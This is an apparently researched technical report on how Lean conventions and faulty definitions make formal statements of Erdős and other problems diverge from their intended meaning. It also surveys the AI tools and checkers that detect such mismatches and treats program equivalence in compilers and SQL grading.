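A fault in a definition can affect every theorem that uses it. Gromov's theorem says that a finitely generated group has polynomial growth exactly when it is virtually nilpotent, a property that all finite groups and the integers have. Under the faulty definition of polynomial growth, only finite groups qualify, so the hard half of the theorem (polynomial growth implies virtual nilpotency) becomes trivial. The other half becomes false, with the integers as a counterexample. A prover could then easily prove the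 first half and raise a false alarm about the second.

The original formal version of Green's problem 58, which concerns sums of two sets, is false at N = 4 as well as at N = 1, the case described earlier. At N = 4, each set needs at least two members, and the sets {1, 3} and {2, 4} have the sums 3, 5, 5 and 7, all prime. Excluding N = 1 would therefore not have repaired the statement. The corrected version uses Lean's notation for "eventually", which requires the claim to hold only for every N beyond some threshold.

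*Formal Conjectures* classes this case as an implicit convention and the polynomial growth case as semantic. But writing "at most C × nᵈ" without "for n ≥ 1" also leaves out a qualifier, so the growth case could arguably count as an implicit convention. The exact figure of 7.9% depends on such classification decisions.

**Subgraph or induced subgraph.** Erdős Problem 128 concerns a graph with n vertices in which every induced subgraph on at least half the vertices has more than n²/50 edges. It asks whether the graph must contain a triangle. As described earlier, the Lean version omitted "induced", which allowed edges to be dropped. Every graph has a subgraph with all its vertices and no edges, so no graph can meet the literal condition. A claim about all graphs that meet an impossible condition is automatically true, so the unstated convention makes a proof trivial, whereas in Green's problem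 it made a disproof trivial.

### How proofs and disproofs expose bad statements

A surprisingly short proof or disproof of an open problem is a warning sign that the problem was misformalized. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's automated prover, regularly tries to prove and disprove statements in the collection. When people inspect the results, they mostly find misformalizations, according to *Formal Conjectures*. An unchecked solution is therefore more likely to reveal a faulty statement than to settle the problem.

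Other provers have had similar results. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly sends a language model's proof attempts to Lean and returns the errors. The system settled eight of 236 statements marked as open, two of them only after the statements were repaired. It also exposed several misformalizations by finding short disproofs, including one of a Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, proved in the early 2000s, that lacked a hypothesis. A disproof of a known theorem immediately shows that something is wrong with the statement, but when the problem is open, the shortness of the argument may be the only clue.

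A formal statement can misstate the original problem even when the verdict is correct. The mathematician Boris Alexeev describes such a case in *Formalization of Erdős problems*, a guest post on Xena from December 2025. Rudolf Ahlswede and Levon Khachatrian had disproved Erdős Problem 56 in 1994 with a counterexample that had a parameter of 212. Alexeev tried to translate their argument into Lean with Aristotle, Harmonic's prover. It instead found a trivial counterexample with parameters as small as 2, because the Lean statement lacked a hypothesis that the source had left partly implicit. Both the intended conjecture and the formal one were false, so only the counterexample showed that they were different claims.

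Test lemmas, which are simple facts that should follow if a definition is right, can catch faults before anyone tries the main problem. For the growth definition, a suitable test lemma would be "the integers have polynomial growth". It has no proof under the faulty version, and trying to prove it would soon lead to the case n = 0. *Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 test statements, and 98.1% of them have a proof in the collection.

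These methods work best when a fault makes a statement easy to settle. A statement that differs from the original but is just as hard can go unnoticed. An audit of 100 statements, half of them solved research problems and half simpler supporting facts, found at least 14 that were unfaithful:

- seven had changed slightly in meaning but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals
- four were impossible to prove as written
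- three were weaker than intended, and at most two of those had a trivial shortcut

Short proofs or disproofs would probably expose at most six of the 14: the four unprovable statements and the two with shortcuts. The audit counts all unfaithful statements, not just those caused by conventions. Such faults can also spread to other tests. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a set of open problems for AI provers, takes the statements of 50 of its 68 conjectures from *Formal Conjectures*.

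### What happened with Erdős Problem 124

In late November 2025, Alexeev left Aristotle running overnight on several open Erdős problems, and by morning it had proved the Lean version of Problem 124. Accounts from people involved at the time show that this version had two separate issues, and two later papers each describe one of them. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the Lean version included an unintended extra hypothesis, which the proof did not use. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call it a misformalization, weaker than what Erdős had intended.

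The problem involves a list of whole numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. For each d, you may choose any distinct powers of d and add them. The question is whether you can reach every sufficiently large integer by adding one such total for each d.

The answer depends on whether the powers start at d⁰ = 1 or at a higher power. If they start at 1, a short argument works:

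1. Put all the powers of all the numbers in order of size. For 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16.
2. Let x be the next power in the list. For each d, the powers already listed add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), by the formula for a geometric series.
3. The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so all the listed powers together add up to at least x − 1.
4. The sums available so far therefore leave no gap before x. Adding x extends the range without creating a gap, so every positive integer is reachable.

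If the powers start at d¹ or higher, the totals in step 2 are smaller by a fixed amount, and the argument fails. The list must also have no common factor. If 3 divided every number in it, for instance, every sum would be a multiple of 3.

Erdős had published both versions. Alexeev explains that Erdős and three co-authors posed one version in 1996, and that it still appeared to be open in December 2025. Shortly before his death, Erdős restated the problem with different hypotheses, and Aristotle solved this later version. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, gave the same account in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion on the Lean community's chat server. He said that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the problem "in at least one source", but that it was the easier of two versions. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, the repaired Lean page,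 now lists the versions separately. The solved one allows powers from d⁰, and the harder one requires a higher starting power and no common factor.

So the Lean statement did have a flaw, an extra hypothesis, but that doesn't explain why the problem was easy. Aristotle's proof never uses the hypothesis, so it still proves the easier version in full. That version came from Erdős's own later text, not from a mistake in the Lean translation. The description by Ammanamanchi and colleagues is fair only if Erdős still meant the 1996 problem. Bloom suggested that Erdős might have miswritten it, but called this pure speculation. He also noted that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

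### Does the Lean code state the theorem?

The same question arises on a larger scale when AI produces both a paper and its Lean code. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with code. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that the code was an implicit reason to accept the results, provided its statements matched those in the papers.

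Buzzard recommends checking this match before anything else. He reports that around 38 (13%) of the 290 papers with Lean code have code that does not even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

The 13% doesn't measure convention mismatch or false claims. OpenAI never said the code covered every main theorem, and a theorem without Lean code can still be true. The figure also doesn't show that the other 252 or so statements are faithful. Buzzard says nobody has checked them all systematically yet, though he has no reason to expect failures.

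For short statements such as the Fermat example, a mathematician who knows Lean can make this check by reading a few lines. Other statements depend on a lot of code. Buzzard describes a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The company Axiom announced a proof of it. The crucial definitions are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

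He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the code defined one of the listed groups incorrectly, the list would probably be incomplete and the theorem false, so no proof would exist. This reasoning works for errors that make a theorem false, but it gives less protection against errors that make a theorem easier to prove, such as a definition of "simple group" that leaves out some of the groups the theorem should cover.

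## Can software tell whether a formal statement keeps the intended meaning?

Software can prove that some formal statements are faulty, for example by finding a counterexample. It can't yet reliably confirm that a statement keeps the intended meaning, and the tools that look for mismatches raise many false alarms. Nearly all the figures below count false alarms from all causes. Only one study traces some of them to conventions, and its experts re-examined ten alarms.

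### Searching for risky operations

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote 12 static checkers, which are programs that inspect Lean statements for known hazards. Most of the checkers look for places where a junk value, such as Lean's 0 for 2 − 3, could change the meaning. They work in four steps:

1. Lean expands the statement into its full internal form, with every type made explicit.
2. The checker searches this form for a risky operation, such as a division, a square root or a subtraction of natural numbers.
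3. It writes down the operation's guard, which is the condition under which the operation has its ordinary meaning. The guard for a/b is b ≠ 0, and the guard for a − b in the natural numbers is b ≤ a.
4. It tries to prove the guard from the statement's hypotheses, using three of Lean's automatic proof methods. It reports a finding only if all three fail.

A hypothesis such as 0 < b therefore prevents a warning about a/b, because b ≠ 0 follows from it.

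One faulty statement in FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 Lean problems, shows what the checkers are meant to catch. The problem compares the set M of values of a² + 1 with the set N of values of b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The second formula equals (b − 2)² + 1, so N contains everything in M as well as the number 1. The Lean version does the subtraction in the natural numbers, where b² − 4b becomes 0 for b = 1, 2 and 3. N therefore loses both 1 and 2 and becomes a proper subset of M, the reverse of the intended answer. The guard, 4b ≤ b², is false for those three values of b, so no method can prove it and the checker should report the subtraction.

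Three other checkers look for outright faults. One searches for a counterexample among small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10. Another tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. The third flags axioms, which are claims accepted in a file without proof.

A convention can make a formal statement's hypotheses contradict each other. An early Lean version of a competition problem described an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. It defined "shortest" to mean that no natural number below N is a period. But 0 counts as a period in Lean, since shifting a word by 0 places changes nothing. The hypotheses were therefore contradictory, and Lean would have accepted a proof of any conclusion.

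Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their checkers on 13 variants of five problem collections and got 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 had a certificate that Lean could check, such as a counterexample. These 398 don't measure convention mismatch, because about half appear to be axioms in a single collection, ProverBench, and 79 are counterexamples, which can result from any kind of mistake. The totals also aren't error rates, because the variants overlap and one statement can trigger several findings.

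### Why many warnings are false

The other 4,435 findings show only that a checker found a risky operation and couldn't prove it safe. There are several possible reasons:

- **The proof methods are too weak.** They prove only about 60% of the guards that actually hold. For example, n² − n never drops below zero for a natural number n, but a method limited to linear arithmetic can't use that fact.
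- **The guard is somewhere else.** A statement may use a type that contains only positive real numbers. The checker sees an ordinary real number and warns about dividing by it.
- **The guard is missing but makes no difference.** The earlier example (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c, which needs no condition on c, is one such case.

The first two produce clear false alarms, but whether the third does depends on what counts as a fault. Ammanamanchi and colleagues label a finding as real whenever a guard is missing, so even a harmless omission would count as a fault. By that standard, 42 of 55 ProverBench findings they labelled by hand were real and 13 were false alarms.

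They then used language models to filter the warnings. They told the models the relevant Lean convention, for instance that x/0 = 0, along with useful facts, such as that every prime is at least 2, and asked whether the guard follows from the hypotheses. On the 55 labelled findings, GPT-5.2 removed ten of the 13 false alarms but also dismissed seven of the 42 real findings.

Across all of ProverBench, the same filter cut 427 findings to 277, and a manual check showed that it kept every finding already known to be real. It may still have dismissed other real findings, since seven of GPT-5.2's 17 dismissals in the labelled test were wrong. At that rate, about 60 of the 150 findings it dismissed across ProverBench would be real.

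### Asking a language model to compare meanings

The static checkers don't take the informal problem as input, so they can't detect that a translator left out a hypothesis. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore gave language models both the informal and formal versions of 92 problems with known labels. For each problem, they asked a separate yes-or-no question about each of six kinds of error, for a total of 552 questions.

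The table shows results for the two models with extended reasoning. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, where 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, all questions | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Recall, all questions | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| F1, definition mismatch | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| F1, specification error | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| F1, quantifier or indexing mismatch | 0.39 | 0.33 |
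| F1, domain mismatch | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| F1, error in the informal problem | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| F1, formalization error | 0.18 | 0.15 |

GPT-5.2 found 91% of the faults, but about three in four of the faults it reported were false alarms. Based on the published figures, it raised roughly 240 false alarms and found fewer than 80 faults. A program that always answered "no error" would have been right about 85% of the time, compared with 54.6% for GPT-5.2.

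Both models did best on definition mismatches, where Lean's object isn't the one the problem means. One example uses Lean's definite integral for a problem that asks for an antiderivative. The models did much worse on formalization errors, such as contradictory premises, which take more reasoning to detect. No category covers only convention mismatches. Truncated subtraction counts as a domain mismatch, and a list that starts at 0 instead of 1 counts as an indexing mismatch.

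Some of the false alarms may be disagreements about categories. The instructions require a "no" if a statement has a different kind of error from the one asked about. But the paper classifies one common fault, a missing n > 0 condition, inconsistently. Its main text treats the fault as a wrong domain, while an example in the instructions calls it a specification error. If a model found the missing condition and classified it as the main text does, its answer would count as a false alarm.

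In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent translate parts of a textbook on differential equations into Lean. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged whether each of 95 Lean statements implied the textbook's version and was implied by it. It marked 40 (42%) as different. Two of the researchers re-graded ten statements it had accepted and ten it had marked as different. They agreed with all ten acceptances and with eight of the ten marked as different. They said the other two were false alarms, in which the model had misinterpreted a standard Mathlib convention.

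In one of the two, the textbook calls a matrix power-bounded if some constant C limits the size of all its powers. The Lean definition takes the constant as an input, so it defines "power-bounded by M". Mathlib users express the textbook's property by writing "there is an M such that the matrix is power-bounded by M". The judge treated M as an extra hypothesis and reported a mismatch.

Two of the ten cases were false alarms, but ten is too few to give a reliable rate. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and the graders were judging their own project's output. At least one other verdict looks doubtful. The Lean version of one theorem dropped a hypothesis that the proof didn't need, which made the theorem more general. The researchers say the judge was right to call this version different, even though their rules allow a more general statement.

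Meek and colleagues also tried a round trip, in which one model translated each Lean statement back into English without seeing the textbook and another compared the result with the original. This method marked 40% of the statements as different, close to the 42% from direct comparison. But the two methods often disagreed about which statements differed. Their verdicts matched on only 72.6% of statements, and chance alone would produce about 52% agreement.

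### Testing what a statement implies

Other researchers test a formal statement through its consequences. The method of Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, has four steps:

1. A language model reads the informal statement and writes a set of probes, which are test claims that should or should not follow from it. Many of them target a particular mistake, such as a dropped hypothesis.
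2. A model translates the probes into Lean.
3. Lean spends up to 30 seconds on each attempt to prove that the formal statement implies a probe or that a probe implies the statement.
4. The program compares the results with the predictions and accepts the statement, rejects it or sends it to a person.

For example, a function that is continuous on a closed interval is also uniformly continuous there. One Lean version of this theorem omitted "closed". A probe about 1/x on the open interval from 0 to 1 exposed the omission, because that function is continuous but not uniformly continuous there.

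The method caught 89.6% of statements with deliberately inserted errors and rejected 3% of faithful ones. A language-model judge with the same false-alarm rate caught 63.3%. Removing the probes that test boundary cases lowered F1 slightly, from 0.91 to 0.88.

Inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so Mohammad and Sheikh also tested 384 machine translations that two experts had labelled. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their method scored 0.77 with the experts and the language-model judge scored 0.58, while the experts scored 0.81 with each other. Most of the method's false alarms (63%) arose because Lean couldn't settle a probe, so better automatic provers should reduce them.

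Mohammad and Sheikh say the method can't detect "convention drift", where a translation follows a different convention but every probe gives the same result. Their example is the theorem that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. The Lean version replaced "group" with "monoid", a similar structure whose elements need not have inverses. They treat this as a difference in convention, but the monoid version is false, so the probes missed a real error. For example, the map that sends a pair of natural numbers to its sum has a trivial kernel, because only (0, 0) maps to 0, but it isn't injective, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) both map to 1.

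The paper's definition of faithfulness as provable equivalence is also too loose, because any two theorems are provably equivalent once both have been proved. By that definition, "2 + 2 = 4" would be a faithful translation of Fermat's Last Theorem. In practice, the 30-second limit helps separate such statements, since Lean can't quickly prove a hard theorem from an easy one. A pass is therefore useful evidence that two statements mean the same thing, but it doesn't guarantee it.

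### Training a model to diagnose errors

In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to identify errors in a translation, locate them and suggest fixes. Two of the 28 kinds of error in their scheme concern Lean's own behaviour, namely truncated arithmetic and operators applied in an unexpected order. To make training data, they had Claude Sonnet 4 insert errors into 17,825 pairs of informal and formal statements that they assumed were correct. Some of these pairs came from FormalMath, ProverBench and CombiBench, in which Ammanamanchi and colleagues found faults. The model may therefore have learned to accept some misformalizations.

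On its developers' own test set, FormalRx-8B had an F1 of 0.88 for deciding whether a statement was faulty and 0.71 for naming the kind of error. The first score is only slightly above the roughly 0.86 that a program would get by rejecting every statement, because about three quarters of the test statements were faulty. Naming the error is much harder, and the best general-purpose model scored only 0.475 on it.

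Wang and colleagues also used ConsistencyCheck, a set of statements from two older collections. Experts had found naturally occurring errors in about a third of them. The last column of the table is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Model | Faulty statements caught | Alarms that were false | Faithful statements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalRx-8B | 65% | 45% | about 27% |
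| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 45% | about 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68% | 18% | about 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 8% | about 2% |

GPT-5-mini caught slightly more errors than the specialised model and raised far fewer false alarms. As with proofs, the model that rejected the fewest correct items also missed the most errors. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the false alarms involved conventions.

False alarms can do harm when a program acts on them. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, built a system that checks a translation and revises the parts that fail, for up to five rounds. Separate judges check whether each symbol has the right meaning, whether each formal statement matches its source sentence and whether the translation covers every claim. Xu and colleagues prove that this process can turn a correct first draft into a wrong one only if a check first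 rejects the draft, because the system returns a draft unchanged if it passes every check.

They also found that giving priority to Lean's verdict can make a translation less faithful. Their system keeps a revision that brings the translation closer to acceptance by Lean even if the judges have flagged a change in meaning, and it kept some revisions of this kind. The system still had the highest fidelity scores of the methods they compared on two Lean collections, but the same model wrote the translations and scored their fidelity.

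### Could any program do this for every text?

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that no program can translate all mathematical prose faithfully. They imagine a textbook with a numbered list of polynomials that have whole-number coefficients. The author picks polynomial number e and defines n as the least natural number for which this equation has no solution in natural numbers:

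pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that, obviously, (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but the phrase "the least natural number" assumes that there is one. If the equation has a solution for every n, then r doesn't exist. Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator must then refuse to translate the passage, so it has to find out whether a suitable n exists. This is difficult for two reasons:

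- For a given n, the translator must find out whether the equation has a solution. The answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, a famous question about such equations, is that no program can do this for every polynomial.
- Even a machine that could do so would have to try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it found an equation without a solution. If there isn't one, the search never ends.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that no program can decide every case when there are nine or more unknowns, even if it can consult a machine that solves the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. They extend the argument to questions with more and more alternating layers of "there is" and "for every". In this sense, they call faithful translation harder than any computational problem.

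They also show how a Lean convention can hide the difficulty. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so the textbook's number doesn't exist. But Lean's operation for the least member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. The translation therefore gets n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the proof. The guard here would be that the set isn't empty, but none of the 12 static checkers described above looks for this operation.

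The argument assumes that a translator must refuse when r doesn't exist. But the translator could instead write "if n is the least number with this property, then the equation holds", or make the existence of n part of the claim. It can do either without knowing whether n exists. The second version is false whenever the textbook's assumption is false, so it preserves the author's error. The undecidable question is then whether the passage is true, which mathematicians face with any claim.

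The result also applies only to programs that must give the right answer for every polynomial in the list. It doesn't rule out a program that settles most cases and reports which ones it can't decide. Similarly, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it will halt, but existing tools can prove that many programs do. Most conventions in this report, such as whether 0 is a natural number, have only a few possible readings, so a checker can try each one.

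Evidence from ordinary texts is more useful for judging current software. In tests by Mohammad and Sheikh, a leading translation model changed the meaning of 19.4% of statements. Bastounis and colleagues also describe a project in which Meta reported translating 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, relying mainly on other AI models to check the meaning. Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as done, but a Lean user who examined them said he couldn't find one without a fatal error. This is one person's account of one book, so it doesn't give an overall error rate.

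People can often resolve a real ambiguity once they notice it. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example of Erdős Problem 978, which asks whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. Attempts to write the question in Lean showed that it needed extra conditions, including that k is greater than 3 and isn't a power of two. The informal statement now includes them.

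### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. In 2026 OpenAI released a proof that, with an external force, a smooth solution can break down in finite time. This established two of the four alternatives in the official statement of the Clay Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI published both a paper and a Lean proof, and Bastounis and colleagues found at least two mismatches between them.

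The first is a lemma that bounds the derivatives of a function. To control m derivatives of the output, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so the Lean version is weaker. Both proofs sum infinitely many terms, one for each frequency. The paper's terms shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency, which is just enough for the sum to be finite. The Lean proof makes them shrink like the inverse fourth power, which requires one more derivative.

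The second is a bound on a term involving pressure. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between two velocity fields, while the Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies in space. The Lean proof also uses a different argument.

The two texts state different bounds, so these aren't convention mismatches. The differences don't show that either proof is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. They argue that Lean's acceptance of one argument doesn't confirm a different argument in prose. Their paper demonstrates this with a short example in which a model turned an incorrect proof into a correct Lean proof.

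If the formal statement is faithful, OpenAI's Lean proof establishes the theorem even if every lemma in the paper differs from its Lean counterpart. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean proof used the formal statement already in that public collection, with changes only to imports, attributes, namespace and notation. OpenAI therefore couldn't have adjusted the statement to suit its proof. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct.

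This reply still assumes the formal statement is faithful, and the audit described earlier found at least 14 unfaithful statements in a sample of 100 from the same collection. But checking one statement and its definitions is much less work than checking the whole proof. The paper's intermediate results need separate review. For example, a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma with m + 4 derivatives can't cite the Lean proof, because the corresponding Lean theorem requires m + 5.

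## When do two programs count as equivalent?

Whether two programs are equivalent depends on which inputs they may receive, which results the checker compares, and what each instruction does under the language's rules. A checker must specify all three before it can answer. Comparing two programs should still be easier than comparing a formal statement with prose, because both programs are already in a formal language.

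Whether two programs count as equivalent can depend on which results are compared. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses several definitions of equivalence across 2,400 program pairs assembled to test language models. For one group of C programs, the internal states must match at every corresponding point. For programs that run on graphics processors, the mathematical output must match, but rounding errors don't count. For solutions to programming contests, only the output on valid inputs counts. In one of the C pairs, both programs return 0, but only one sets an internal variable to 1 along the way. The two programs are inequivalent under that group's rule but would be equivalent under the contest rule.

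### The midpoint of two integers

Binary search finds an item in a sorted array by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining range. It therefore needs the index halfway between a and b, which a programmer can write in two ways:

(a + b)/2

a + (b − a)/2

If integers can be arbitrarily large and division rounds down, the formulas a + ⌊(b − a)/2⌋ and ⌊(a + b)/2⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, always agree, because adding the whole number a before or after rounding gives the same result.

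C and Java round toward zero instead. Their standard integers have 32 bits on most machines, so the largest is 2,147,483,647. In Java, a sum above this maximum wraps around to a negative number. The table shows what Java returns.

| a | b | (a + b)/2 | a + (b − a)/2 | Cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Rounding |
| −3 | 0 | −1 | −2 | Rounding |
| 1,073,741,824 | 1,073,741,824 | −1,073,741,824 | 1,073,741,824 | a + b overflows |
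| −2,000,000,000 | 2,000,000,000 | 0 | −2,147,483,648 | b − a overflows |

In the first row, the first formula rounds 1.5 down to 1. The second rounds −1.5 up to −1 and adds it to 3, which gives 2. Without overflow, the formulas differ exactly when a + b is odd and has the opposite sign to b − a.

Array indices satisfy 0 ≤ a ≤ b, which rules out three of the four rows. Neither a + b nor b − a is negative, so the two formulas round the same way. The second formula cannot overflow, because b − a is at most b and the final result lies between a and b. The first formula can still overflow if the array has more than about a billion elements.

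Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported this overflow in a binary search that Jon Bentley had proved correct in a well-known textbook. A proof that treats integers as unbounded can't reveal it. According to *a survey of binary search*, Bloch's suggested repairs included the second formula, and programmers have since debated whether the algorithm or the integer type is at fault.

Suppose a checker compares the two formulas and reports that they differ at a = 3 and b = 0. This is a real difference for a general averaging function, but a false alarm for a binary search, which never produces those inputs. Similarly, the overflow at 1,073,741,824 is a bug in a library that accepts arrays of that size, but not in a program whose arrays never exceed a thousand elements. If nobody has stated the input range, the counterexample alone can't show which case applies.

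### Refinement

A compiler translates source code into machine code and rewrites it along the way to make it faster. These rewrites only have to satisfy refinement, a weaker condition than equivalence, which means that for every input, the new program may do only what the old one allowed.

The difference between equivalence and refinement matters when a language leaves some behaviour undefined, so that a program may do anything. In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr compare a function that divides x by y with one that does the same but returns 8888 when y is 0. Division by zero is undefined in the language they use, so 8888 is as acceptable as any other result. The second function therefore refines the first, but the first doesn't refine the second because it replaces a definite result with undefined behaviour.

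Whether replacing one midpoint formula with the other is a refinement depends on the language. In C, overflow of an ordinary signed integer is undefined. For array indices, replacing (a + b)/2 with a + (b − a)/2 is therefore a refinement, because the formulas agree wherever the first is defined, but the reverse replacement is not. In Java, neither replacement is a refinement, because overflow has a defined result and the formulas give different results when a + b overflows. A checker that required refinement would reject Bloch's repair in Java, even though the repair is meant to change the result.

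### How Alive2 checks a compiler

Translation validation checks each rewrite a compiler makes, instead of trying to prove the whole compiler correct. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Alive2*, built a tool that does this for LLVM, a compiler framework used for C, C++, Rust and Swift. It works in four steps:

1. It reads a function before and after a rewrite, in LLVM's intermediate language.
2. It turns each value into a formula with a flag for "poison", LLVM's term for the result of certain invalid operations, such as shifting a 32-bit number by 32 places.
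3. It introduces a new variable every time the function reads an "undef" value, such as the contents of uninitialised memory, because LLVM allows each read to give a different result.
4. It asks a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, for an input on which the new function does something the old one didn't allow.

The third step can change the verdict even on simple code. If x is undef, the two reads in x + x may return 3 and 4, so the sum can be odd, while 2 × x is always even. Replacing x + x with 2 × x is therefore a refinement, but replacing 2 × x with x + x isn't. Lopes and colleagues say that a tool without support for undefined behaviour would raise too many false alarms to be practical.

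By 2021, running Alive2 on LLVM's own tests had led to reports of 47 new bugs, 28 of which developers had fixed. These include ordinary programming mistakes, so the total doesn't measure convention mismatch. But some disagreements came from gaps in the written rules of LLVM's intermediate language.

LLVM's "select" instruction picks one of two values according to a condition. LLVM's rules didn't clearly define the result when an input is poison, and there were at least five possible readings. Under one, the result is poison if any input is, while under another, a poison value that isn't picked has no effect. Turning an if-else into a select can introduce poison under the first reading but is safe under the second. Lopes and colleagues found that different parts of LLVM relied on different readings, so rewrites that could each be correct under their own convention had together compiled real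 programs incorrectly.

NaN, the "not a number" value in floating-point arithmetic, has several possible bit patterns. LLVM's developers had not agreed on whether converting a NaN to an integer must preserve its pattern, and either answer would make some existing optimisations incorrect. Alive2 allows the pattern to change, so if it flags an optimisation that relies on preserving the pattern, the alarm may be real or false depending on which rule is correct.

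Lopes and colleagues insist only that LLVM follow a consistent reading, even if it isn't theirs. Their work led to eight changes to its reference manual. Some problems need a change to the language itself. *Translation Validation of Bounded Exhaustive Test Cases*, an account of an earlier search for LLVM bugs, describes six bugs that developers could fix and others that came from the rules for undefined behaviour. Researchers are still working on those rules. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026) cites a June 2026 paper on removing undef from LLVM.

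Alive2 is designed to avoid false alarms, even if it misses some bugs. For example, it checks only a limited number of iterations of a loop, so it can miss a bug that appears later. It also checks fixed integer sizes, and a rewrite that is correct for 32-bit integers may fail for another size. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) presents a successor that uses language models and Lean to address these limits.

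### Missing values, duplicates and row order

Database queries raise the same problem. SQL, the standard query language, uses NULL for a missing value, and any ordinary comparison with NULL gives "unknown" instead of true or false. Consider a query for staff whose department hasn't closed:

SELECT name FROM staff WHERE dept NOT IN (SELECT dept FROM closed)

Suppose Ana works in Legal, and the list of closed departments contains Sales and NULL. Most readers would expect Ana's name in the result, but SQL returns nothing:

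1. NOT IN requires Legal to differ from Sales and also from NULL.
2. The first comparison is true and the second is unknown, so the whole condition is unknown.
3. WHERE keeps only the rows for which the condition is true, so it drops Ana.

A programmer could instead use NOT EXISTS to ask for staff with no matching row in the closed list. That query returns Ana, because no row matches Legal. The two queries are equivalent if neither department column can contain NULL, so a checker that reports this counterexample raises a false alarm unless the database allows NULL there.

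A checker also has to decide whether duplicates and row order matter. It can compare results as sets, where neither matters; as bags, where only duplicates matter; or as lists, where both matter.

| First result | Second result | As sets | As bags | As lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, Paris, Paris | Paris, Rome | Same | Different | Different |
| Rome, Paris, Paris | Paris, Paris, Rome | Same | Same | Different |

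How to compare two programs' outputs depends on the question. The order of the results matters for "list the cities from largest to smallest" but not for "which cities have an office?"

### Grading database queries

Text-to-SQL systems turn a question in ordinary language into a database query. Benchmarks usually grade them by running the system's query and a human-written reference query on one test database and comparing the results. BIRD, a widely used benchmark, compares the results as sets, ignoring row order and duplicate rows. Two queries that aren't equivalent can pass this test by coincidence.

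*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver to search for small databases, with up to five rows per table, on which the two queries give different results. On 1,533 BIRD questions, this check lowered the measured accuracy of ten systems by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. The top-ranked system dropped from 71.3% to 58.8%.

Many of the newly rejected answers weren't wrong. The researchers inspected 50 of the top system's rejected queries and attributed 26% of the differences to errors by the system, 10% to ambiguous questions and most of the rest to errors in the reference queries. One ambiguous question asked how many male patients had been tested, diagnosed with Behçet disease and not admitted to hospital. One query counted patients and the other their examinations. Both returned 2 on the official database, so the official test couldn't detect the difference.

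*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied a stricter test that runs each query on dozens of databases. Two SQL experts judged 1,028 answers from two models without seeing the test's verdicts. They considered only about 37% of the rejected answers wrong, so roughly 63% of the rejections were false alarms. They also considered 15% to 18% of the accepted answers wrong.

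To find the causes, Liu and colleagues had an AI reviewer label 521 answers from four models that had passed on the original database but failed the stricter test:

| Label | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| The question doesn't settle the point on which the queries differ | 37.4% |
| The answer is wrong | 26.1% |
| The reference query is probably faulty | 20.5% |
| The test data are unrealistic | 15.9% |

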